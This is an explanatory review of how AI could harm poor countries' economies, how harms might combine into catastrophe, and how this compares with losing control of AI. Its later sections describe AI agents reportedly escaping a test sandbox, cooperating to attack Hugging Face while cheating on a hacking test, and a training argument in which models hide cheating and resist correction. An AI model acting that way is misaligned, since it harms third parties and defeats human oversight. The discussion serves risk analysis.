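Losing factory jobs would probably do more harm than losing call-centre jobs, because factories can employ people with little schooling. In a 2022 IMF model by Alonso and colleagues, robots could make some poor countries poorer for a time. Robots save the most money where wages are high, so investment would move from poor countries to rich ones. But factory work was already becoming less available as a route out of poverty. The economist Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that factory employment was peaking earlier in developing countries, and at lower incomes, than it had in Europe.

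AI may also create exports. If it makes software cheaper, companies may order more of it, and some of that work could go to Indian programmers. Microsoft points out that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, despite AI coding tools.

### Profits abroad and dependence

When a Nigerian company replaces clerks with a subscription to an American model, part of what it used to pay in local wages leaves the country. Nigeria also loses the income tax on those wages. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the benefit stays with the Nigerian company and its customers, but a monopolist could take much of it by charging more.

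Under the usual international rules, a country can't tax a foreign company's profits unless the company has a physical presence there. Kenya gets around this by assuming that a foreign digital company's profit is 10% of its Kenyan sales and taxing that profit at 30%, which amounts to 3% of sales. Keeping such taxes can harm a country's trade relations. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

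Foreign suppliers can also withdraw their systems. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara sued. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect, but a later administration could bring it back.

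### What the IMF's model predicts

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimated how much AI might add to each region's economy over ten years. They assumed that a country's productivity gain depends on its *exposure* (the share of its jobs that involve many tasks AI can help with or do), its *preparedness* (an index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and its *access* to AI technology. Compared with the United States, the gain in country *i* is:

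$$\text{gain}_i = \text{gain}_{US} \times \frac{\text{preparedness}_i \times \text{exposure}_i}{\text{preparedness}_{US} \times \text{exposure}_{US}} \times \text{access}_i$$

In sectors that mostly serve local customers, such as shops and hospitals, the United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and 0.67 for exposure, while low-income countries score 0.35 and 0.47. With full access, low-income countries would therefore get about 32% of the American productivity gain in those sectors. Cerutti and colleagues fed these gains into a model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment and trade.

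| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

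The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but even in the high case, this would make the American economy only 2.6% larger relative to theirs than it would otherwise have been. A poor country could make up the difference by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year.

If export restrictions halved the productivity gains from AI in low-income and emerging economies other than China, their GDP gains would shrink by about one percentage point. The US gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries. If each of these countries instead became as well prepared for AI as the best-prepared country in its group, the gap would narrow but not close.

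These figures probably understate the danger, because the model leaves out most of the ways people fear AI could widen inequality between countries. In the model, no one owns companies abroad, so profits never leave the country. There is also no unemployment, and AI only makes workers more productive. Cerutti and colleagues call their results scenarios rather than forecasts.

UNDP expects much larger effects than the IMF, with AI adding around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years that would make the region's economy about 22% larger, whereas the IMF's high case is a gain of 3.5% for China and 3.0% for most of emerging Asia. UNDP doesn't estimate how far countries would diverge.

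### The case that poor countries gain most

An AI doctor is most useful where human doctors are scarce, and low-income countries have roughly a tenth as many doctors per person as rich countries. AI may also let poor countries skip expensive steps in development. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, which let Kenyans make payments and get loans by mobile phone, without bank branches. AI prices are falling fast, and companies such as China's DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Users can keep running these models even if the developer later withdraws them, though they still need chips and electricity.

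People in poorer countries seem to be using AI in ways that could help them catch up. Infobae reports that learning and gaining new skills stand out among uses in the Global South in Microsoft's latest data.

Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who could ask a chatbot questions through WhatsApp. Over 17 months, the teachers used it more often than web search for help with teaching. The chatbot's answers cost 87% less than web search results because web pages use much more mobile data, and other teachers who did not know the source rated the chatbot's answers more helpful. This shows that AI can be useful with a poor connection, but it does not show that pupils learned more.

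Several field trials have measured results:

| Trial | What people received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, secondary pupils | Six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| Ghana, about 1,000 pupils | An hour a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp for eight months | Maths scores 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Kenya, 39,849 clinic visits | Software that warned clinicians of possible mistakes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but no clear difference in patients' recovery |
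| Kenya, 640 small-business owners | Business advice from GPT-4 on WhatsApp | No average effect; stronger businesses did about 15% better and weaker ones 8% worse |

The two school trials gave pupils more learning time than the comparison groups, so ordinary lessons in that extra time might have produced some of the same gains. In the clinic trial, which OpenAI ran with the clinics' owner, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the software later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so even this large trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

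In the business trial, the weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems, which generic tips did not solve, so access alone may not be enough. Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana are also not among the poorest countries, where fewer people have a phone and reliable power.

### A temporary gap or a permanent one

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last people adopt them. If AI is spreading along the same curve in the North and South, with the South a few years behind, the gap in adoption will widen before it closes. Microsoft's latest figures imply that the gap would peak at about 18 percentage points, with 59% of the North and 41% of the South using AI, assuming a standard S-shaped curve that ends with everybody using it. Anthropic also notes that the early use of important technologies has usually been concentrated in a few places.

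But poor countries can catch up in adopting a technology without catching up in income. Schellekens cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner over the past two centuries. However, people there used them less intensively than people in rich countries did, and this accounts for much of the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. A measure of AI adoption that counts a single visit to a chatbot might not detect the same pattern.

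Even a gap that lasts a century need not be permanent. Poor countries can normally catch up because capital is scarce there, so an extra machine adds more to output than it would in a rich country. Full automation would remove this advantage, because output would then be proportional to capital. Two countries with the same technology that reinvested the same share of output would grow at the same rate. Their relative incomes would never change:

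$$\frac{Y_1(t)}{Y_2(t)} = \frac{K_1(0)}{K_2(0)}$$

Here *Y* is output and *K*(0) is the capital each country started with. A country that began with 50 times as much capital as another would still have 50 times the output a century later, although both would be far richer. If the richer country also kept the best technology to itself, the ratio would grow.

The gap would therefore be permanent only if automation were nearly complete and poor countries could not close it by saving more, attracting foreign investment, selling scarce minerals or receiving large transfers. Nothing measured so far shows that these conditions will hold, so the case for a permanent gap remains theoretical. The evidence on adoption fits a temporary gap at least as well.

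### Sharing computing power and benefits

Few countries can afford to build everything AI needs, so UNDP wants neighbouring countries to pool computing power, data and basic models as regional public goods. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries. A more ambitious proposal is the "windfall clause" of O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that reached, for example, 1% of world output. Making the promise now would cost companies almost nothing, but somebody would have to enforce it against companies that might by then be more powerful than any before them.

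The money committed so far is modest. Current AI, a partnership that supports public-interest AI, started in 2025 with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have promised $50 million in funding and technology to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. India is spending about $1.2 billion on its own AI programme, which includes renting chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. Few poor countries could afford to do the same.

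Microsoft estimates that nearly 4 billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. Even the full $3 billion would be only about 75 cents per person. For countries that lack these basics, Cerutti and colleagues recommend investing first in digital infrastructure and education, which would be worth having even if AI proved less useful than expected. Free access to a foreign company's model would be quicker to provide, but it would leave these countries just as dependent on that company.

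## How these harms could combine into a catastrophe

Forged recordings, biased AI assistants, lost wages and greater inequality between countries are serious harms, but it isn't obvious how any of them on its own could kill millions of people or ruin humanity's future. People who expect a catastrophe usually argue that the harms would make each other worse, until societies could no longer cope with the next emergency.

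### Bales's polycrisis model

The most careful version of this argument is in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) by Bales, a philosopher at Oxford. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, and unemployment. Bales also argues that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would have done separately, and that the combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to be one.

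Most of the argument depends on the interaction. Bales describes four ways in which AI's harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind:

- Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the established order. Bales draws here on Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In their accounts, inequality leaves many ambitious people unable to join the elite, and some of them try to overthrow it.
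- A run of emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as the pandemic did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could shelter in private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix the problems would notice them least.
- People who no longer agreed on the facts would struggle to agree on what to do.

Bales assumes that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an AI agent that pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual stories of a sudden AI takeover, but they apply only to the start of the crisis. Bales drops them when he considers where it might lead.

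He wants to show that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He compares his method to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail, which doesn't require engineers to prove that it will, and he deliberately leaves out benefits such as AI that defends computers against attack. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it isn't enough to judge how worried to be.

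### The arithmetic of a weaker response

AI could act as a risk factor by weakening the response to a crisis that it did not cause. Suppose that a disaster happens only if a severe crisis arrives and the response fails:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{crisis}) \times P(\text{failed response} \mid \text{crisis})$$

If the crisis has a 10% chance of happening and the response has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 1%. If distrust and exhausted institutions raise the chance of failure to 20%, the chance of disaster doubles to 2%.

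AI might also make crises more common, for example by helping terrorists to develop a pathogen. The table shows the chance of disaster in each case, again with invented numbers:

| | Response fails 10% of the time | Response fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis has a 10% chance | 1% | 2% |
| Crisis has a 20% chance | 2% | 4% |

Each change alone adds one percentage point, but both together add three. The combined effect of several harms can therefore be larger than the sum of their separate effects. This requires only that one harm makes crises more frequent and another makes responses worse.

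Most failed responses would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, because survivors would rebuild. If humanity could never recover from 1% of these disasters, the existential risk in this example would rise from 0.01% to 0.04%.

Feedback could raise the total much further. Bales gives the example of disinformation that makes a society work less well, which costs jobs, which leaves people alienated and more willing to believe disinformation. If each trip round the loop adds a fraction *g* of the harm that the previous trip added, an initial harm *H* grows to:

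$$H_{\text{total}} = \frac{H}{1-g}, \qquad 0 \le g < 1$$

When *g* is 0.5 the harm doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or above, it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A polycrisis that ends civilisation probably needs some loop with a *g* near or above 1, and Bales doesn't estimate *g* for any loop.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how such a process might end in irreversible collapse. In what she calls "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until it cannot recover from a further shock. She contrasts this with "decisive" risk, the more familiar story in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity in one abrupt event.

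She borrows her account of the process from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A small disturbance, such as a trading error, spreads along existing connections, as when other automated traders react to it. Failures then cascade because each one puts more strain on whatever is still working, as one failed power station can overload the next. Finally, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that bends slightly under pressure and then shatters.

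She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Political deadlock and companies' resistance to higher taxes have prevented an adequate basic income. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

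An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow under the strain and spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

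The scenario makes the idea vivid, but the trigger is so large that the effect of the earlier damage is hard to see. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Showing that accumulated damage matters would require comparing the effects of the same attack on a society with these weaknesses and on one without them.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That connectedness explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody would recover from it. The pandemic reached almost every country within months, yet the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

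### Carvalho's amplifiers

A collapse might be harder to reverse if AI also removed the means of recovery. The Oxford economist Carvalho fears that elites would stop making concessions to people whose work they no longer needed. Carvalho describes two other processes that could worsen the damage.

In one scenario, the whole economy becomes concentrated in the hands of AI companies. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of losing to a rival country exempt these companies from ordinary rules. This helps the companies buy up firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, in what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". Since AI also matters for national security, the companies become partners of the state. They could then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off AI systems it can't do without.

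Human ability could also decline. People may put less effort into learning skills that AI already has, and they will have fewer skilled people to imitate. AI would then overtake humans partly because humans were getting worse. Carvalho thinks output could shrink, whereas Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation combine low wages with rapid growth.

Carvalho presents these outcomes as unlikely. He acknowledges that the economic concentration depends on whether competitors can cheaply catch up with the leading companies, which powerful open-weight models make easier. His own example of the board game Go also counts against a general decline in human ability. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023, a human beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses.

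His closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, which shows that a society can lose its livelihood, institutions and sense of purpose together. But colonists also brought epidemics, seized land and killed people, so the comparison can't show what new technology and economic change would do by themselves.

### Low trust and the pandemic

These scenarios have not happened, but some of the causal links in them have precedents unrelated to AI. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, was a test of whether societies with little trust handle an emergency badly. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for differences such as income, altitude and season, then looked for factors that might explain the remaining variation.

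Official ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic explained almost none of the differences in their infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government had fewer infections, and those where people trusted each other had fewer still. If trust caused these differences, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by 40.3%.

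The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Trust made no clear difference to the share of infected people who died, so more trust would have reduced deaths roughly in proportion to infections. That implies about 2 million fewer deaths with more trust in government, or 6 million fewer with more trust between people. By this rough calculation, low trust caused enough deaths to pass MIT FutureTech's threshold of one million for the most severe harms, but not the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested for a global catastrophe.

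The study shows a correlation, which doesn't establish that trust reduced infections. Countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and less income inequality. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Income inequality itself had no significant relationship with infections, but it was closely associated with low trust between people, so it may have had an indirect effect.

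Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also found that trust helped in a study of deaths in mainly rich countries, but that the level of trust before the pandemic mattered less as it went on. Authoritarian countries did no better than the others. Casey also reviews research in which trust between people did harm, perhaps because those who trust their neighbours mix with them more and take fewer precautions. Deaths may also lower trust in government, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

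AI contributes to this chain only if it lowers people's trust in each other. The experiments with fakes and chatbots measured trust in the media or opinions about policies and politicians, so they provide very little evidence about whether AI makes people trust their neighbours less. A country's level of trust also reflects decades of experience, so a sudden drop might have different effects from long-standing low trust.

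### Machines, failed banks and extremism

There is stronger evidence that lost livelihoods can cause unrest. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by beating grain from its husks by hand, and threshing machines took over this work. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

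This difference might be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay soil kept machines out for a reason unrelated to the labourers' anger. Parishes with more clay had fewer riots in 1830, but had been no calmer before the machines spread. The machines therefore very likely caused unrest.

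The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per recorded machine, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. But the records, mostly newspaper advertisements, missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine may therefore represent several real ones.

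Machines seem to have caused only about a third as much rioting in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, as elsewhere. Their effect was greater where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method for these comparisons and treat them as suggestive. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so the important question is why the forest was dry. The triggers in 1830 included a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

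The riots did not bring down the state. The army suppressed them, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832. Caprettini and Voth also point out that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare so far. Threshing machines took away the main winter income of much of the workforce, whereas the evidence so far suggests that AI has mainly reduced hiring of young people in a few occupations.

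Economic shocks can also change who governs. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, governments' majorities shrank, and the number of violent riots doubled. Recessions without a financial crisis, even very deep ones, had much weaker political effects. These are correlations, but they suggest that AI would be more likely to radicalise voters by causing a financial crash than by slowly eliminating jobs.

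*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, a study of Germany by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, comes closer to proving the cause. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, and a major bank, Danatbank, failed between those elections. The study compared places by how much they had depended on the bank before it failed. Nazi votes rose more in the places that had depended on it most, especially in cities with a history of antisemitism. The places that had depended most on the bank also had more pogroms and deportations later.

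This is the best historical evidence for the interaction in Bales's model. Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish financiers for the crash, and Danatbank's manager was Jewish. The economic shock did more damage where more people were ready to believe a hateful story about who had caused it. The number of deaths that resulted makes this a catastrophe, but it was not permanent, since West Germany was a prosperous democracy within two decades.

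### False information and war

A false report could cause a catastrophe much faster by starting a war. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and nothing more happened. In August 1964 the United States Congress authorised military action in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never took place.

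These cases show that leaders sometimes act on false information, but not that false information often causes wars. American officials already wanted to put more pressure on North Vietnam, so the false report may have given them an opportunity to act more than a reason to. Armed forces also have ways to check whether a report is true. In November 1979 a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack, but officers found within minutes that satellites and radar had detected nothing. A deepfake of a general would have to pass similar checks. It would be most dangerous if leaders had only minutes to decide or no longer trusted the channels they used for checking.

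There seems to be no good causal estimate of how much false information raises the risk of war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence on a related danger. It describes 43 role-playing games in which people acted as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The games show how people might reason under such pressure, but their outcomes depend on the designers' rules, and they concern arms races rather than false information.

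### A regime that nobody can remove

A society could also suffer an existential catastrophe without collapsing. In Bales's account of extreme power concentration, a small group gains most of the benefits of AI. Surveillance and automated armies protect the group, while disinformation makes it harder for courts, parliaments and competition authorities to intervene. The group then uses its power to gain more power. Most people might be poor and afraid for as long as the group stayed in control, and humanity would lose whatever better future it could have had.

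Permanence is a much stronger requirement than a long life. If a regime has a constant chance *h* of falling in any year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is:

$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ years}) = (1-h)^t$$

A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced that yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To be permanent, it would have to keep the yearly risk close to zero through every change of ruler and technology.

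Some evidence suggests that AI can make popular revolt less of a threat to governments. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. But older forms of surveillance did not guarantee a regime's survival. East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers, yet the government fell in 1989 after Moscow stopped supporting it with force and East German security forces held back from shooting the crowds.

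An automated army would remove that last obstacle, the risk that soldiers refuse to fire. A ruler would still have to fear the people who controlled the machines. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. AI could reduce this threat by watching officials as closely as it watches citizens, or by replacing them, but the ruler would then depend on whoever built and maintained the AI.

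Manipulation and concentrated wealth would protect a regime from other threats. Propaganda tailored to each citizen could reduce the demand for change, and income from machines would let the regime pay its supporters without taxing anyone. But it could still lose a war, so a permanent regime would have to control the whole world, or share it with other regimes that were equally secure and never fought a serious war with each other. Each part of this scenario is plausible, and surveillance is already in use, but the claim that the parts would work together indefinitely is supported only by argument.

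### Why societies might recover

Critics object that these scenarios underestimate how well people adapt. In most of the historical cases, the damage eventually faded or led to reform. Most of the political effects Funke and colleagues measured had disappeared ten years after the financial crisis. Carvalho himself says industrialisation avoided catastrophe partly because countries introduced universal suffrage and the welfare state.

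People have also overestimated the dangers of new media before. Newspapers reported that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* had caused mass panic across America in 1938, but they had largely invented the panic. A ratings survey that night found that only 2% of respondents were listening to the play.

Radio did contribute to mass killing in Rwanda, though. One station urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, but hills happened to block its signal in some villages. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared those villages with ones that could receive it, and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts caused about 10% of the participation in the 1994 genocide. Propaganda can be deadly where a conflict already exists and armed groups are ready to act, even if few people believe everything they hear.

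In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies will have time to adjust because organisations need decades to change how they work, even if AI's abilities improve quickly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned the buildings around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause. Their argument is about how fast people put AI to use, so the very fast progress in AI models since they wrote doesn't refute it on its own.

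Slow adoption protects workers better than it protects the public from fraud or propaganda. A hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal can start using the same model immediately. Attackers may therefore have better tools for a time than the institutions they attack. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, loss of trust and mass surveillance among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology.

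Harms could also offset each other. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI could make governments more capable. The Swing riots may have held back the technology that caused them. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. Some of the feared outcomes also conflict, since a state too weak to provide basic services could hardly run perfect surveillance. Bales replies that some states might weaken while others grew stronger, or that disorder might bring to power a dictator who then rebuilt the state.

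The best answer to the resilience objection is that adaptation takes time and depends on things AI might damage. English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, more than 50 years after they rioted. Reform also required people who could organise, a press that could report their complaints, and elites who had some reason to listen. Countries in trouble have also usually been able to get help from others, which would be harder if AI caused similar crises everywhere at once. These are good reasons not to take recovery for granted, but they don't show that it would fail.

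### Finding the threshold

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is difficult to test because she doesn't specify how much damage a society can survive. If a society gets through a crisis, a supporter can always say it had not yet reached the threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds to later work and calls for simulations, regular monitoring and a search for early warning signs. She argues that a complicated model is more realistic than a simple story about one superintelligent machine, but a realistic model is of little use if no observation could count against it.

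The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained in 2009 that lakes, climates and financial markets may recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If AI is making societies less resilient, they should also take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. Researchers could test this by measuring how long customers take to return their money to a solvent bank after a false rumour, or how long hospitals take to resume normal work after a cyberattack.

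Researchers would have to compare places where AI is widespread with similar places where it is not, because recovery times also change for other reasons. If recoveries became steadily longer where AI is widespread, that would be the first direct evidence of accumulative risk. If they stayed the same or became shorter, perhaps because AI was also helping to repair the damage, the hypothesis would be much weaker.

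## How these harms compare with losing control of AI

The harms described so far would leave people able to correct AI systems or switch them off, if they could agree to do it. Losing control of AI would remove that option. Researchers disagree about whether these harms or loss of control deserve more attention, and about how far anyone can deal with one problem while ignoring the other.

### The case for expecting loss of control

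The argument starts with training, where developers reward a model for high scores on tasks. A score is only a rough measure of what they want, and a model that cheats undetected can score as well as one that does the job properly, or better. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, the model may learn to hide it. A capable enough model might then get the best score by preventing people from correcting it at all. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, gives an example of where this could lead, in which a system bypasses human oversight and alters the Earth's environment on a huge scale, killing everyone through indifference.

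Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on this danger in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would have as little chance as one person against the US army.

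Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano calls any figure a subjective opinion and has no mathematical model behind his warning. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said the chance of a takeover would be close to 50% if companies developed AI as fast as they could, though he expects them to go slower. October's advances in mathematics, which he thinks exceeded those of the previous decade, had alarmed him because AI might soon speed up AI research in the same way.

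The most striking evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack and divided up the work. Christiano says the agents were cheating to get a good mark on the test.

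Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, liken the incident to a takeover attempt but name two stages it never reached, in which the agents would come to treat people as obstacles to overcome and would aim for complete control. These are big differences. The agents were taking a hacking test, so it is not surprising that they hacked. It is more worrying that so many of them cooperated to get past their developer's safety barrier. It is still a prediction that more capable systems would go on to resist their developers.

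*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical review, breaks the usual extinction argument into three steps. AI must improve itself explosively, this must produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence must have goals that are lethal to people. If each step had a 50% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of extinction would be 12.5%. The review predates the Hugging Face attack. That attack makes it easier to believe that AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend, but gives little evidence about whether those goals would be lethal.

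### The two dangers side by side

| | Social destabilisation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People and organisations use AI in harmful ways, or in harmless ways with harmful combined effects | AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction |
| AI capability needed | Today's models are enough for many of the harms, but not for full automation | Enough to outmanoeuvre companies and governments |
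| Speed | Mostly years or decades, though a bank run or war could start in hours | Possibly months, if AI rapidly improves itself |
| Visibility | People see the harm but struggle to prove that AI caused it | AI systems might hide the problem until late |
| Worst outcome | Mass death or a permanent tyranny | Human extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Reversibility | Societies have usually recovered in the past | Probably none after a full takeover |
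| Evidence so far | Experiments show AI changing beliefs, and labour markets show possible early effects | AI systems have cheated and escaped a test environment, but none has taken over |
| Who can act | Governments, platforms, employers, news organisations and voters | Mainly a few AI companies and the governments that regulate them |

The difference in reversibility matters most for policy, because it determines whether trial and error will work. A country can pass a law on labelling deepfakes, find that people ignore it, and pass a better one. If a safety method fails on an AI system that is able to take over, developers may not get a second attempt. They can learn from failures in weaker systems, but only if those systems fail in the same way as stronger ones.

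Unemployment figures are public, but most evidence about how the newest models behave belongs to the companies that built them, so few people can see it. Infobae reports that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data. According to Christiano, they reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish their results. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises Christiano's worry that, if development goes quickly, the people responsible for assessing the risk would probably notice too late.

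### How experts rated the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of danger on a single scale. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and environmental damage. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

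For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The experts considered one scenario in which governments and companies added no new safeguards against AI risks, and another in which governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

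On average, the experts gave the centralisation of power an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, compared with about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals and 12.8% for false information. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, the centralisation of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44. Both were among the five most severe risks, unlike AI pursuing its own goals, large-scale disinformation, and inequality and unemployment.

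With cost-effective safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe was 11% for the centralisation of power, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. It was between 5% and 10% for both false information and large-scale disinformation.

These categories overlap. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads unintentionally, while "disinformation" covers deliberate campaigns, surveillance and censorship. The "centralisation of power" category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is hard to separate from inequality. The figures are also too uncertain to rank the categories firmly, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for the centralisation of power and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

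The "catastrophic" level on this scale starts far below an existential catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. MIT FutureTech explains that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm would reach. A loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's, which was about $125 billion in the United States in 2005, would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Catastrophic is the top level, so the scale rates such a loss the same as human extinction and cannot show which risk has the worse extreme.

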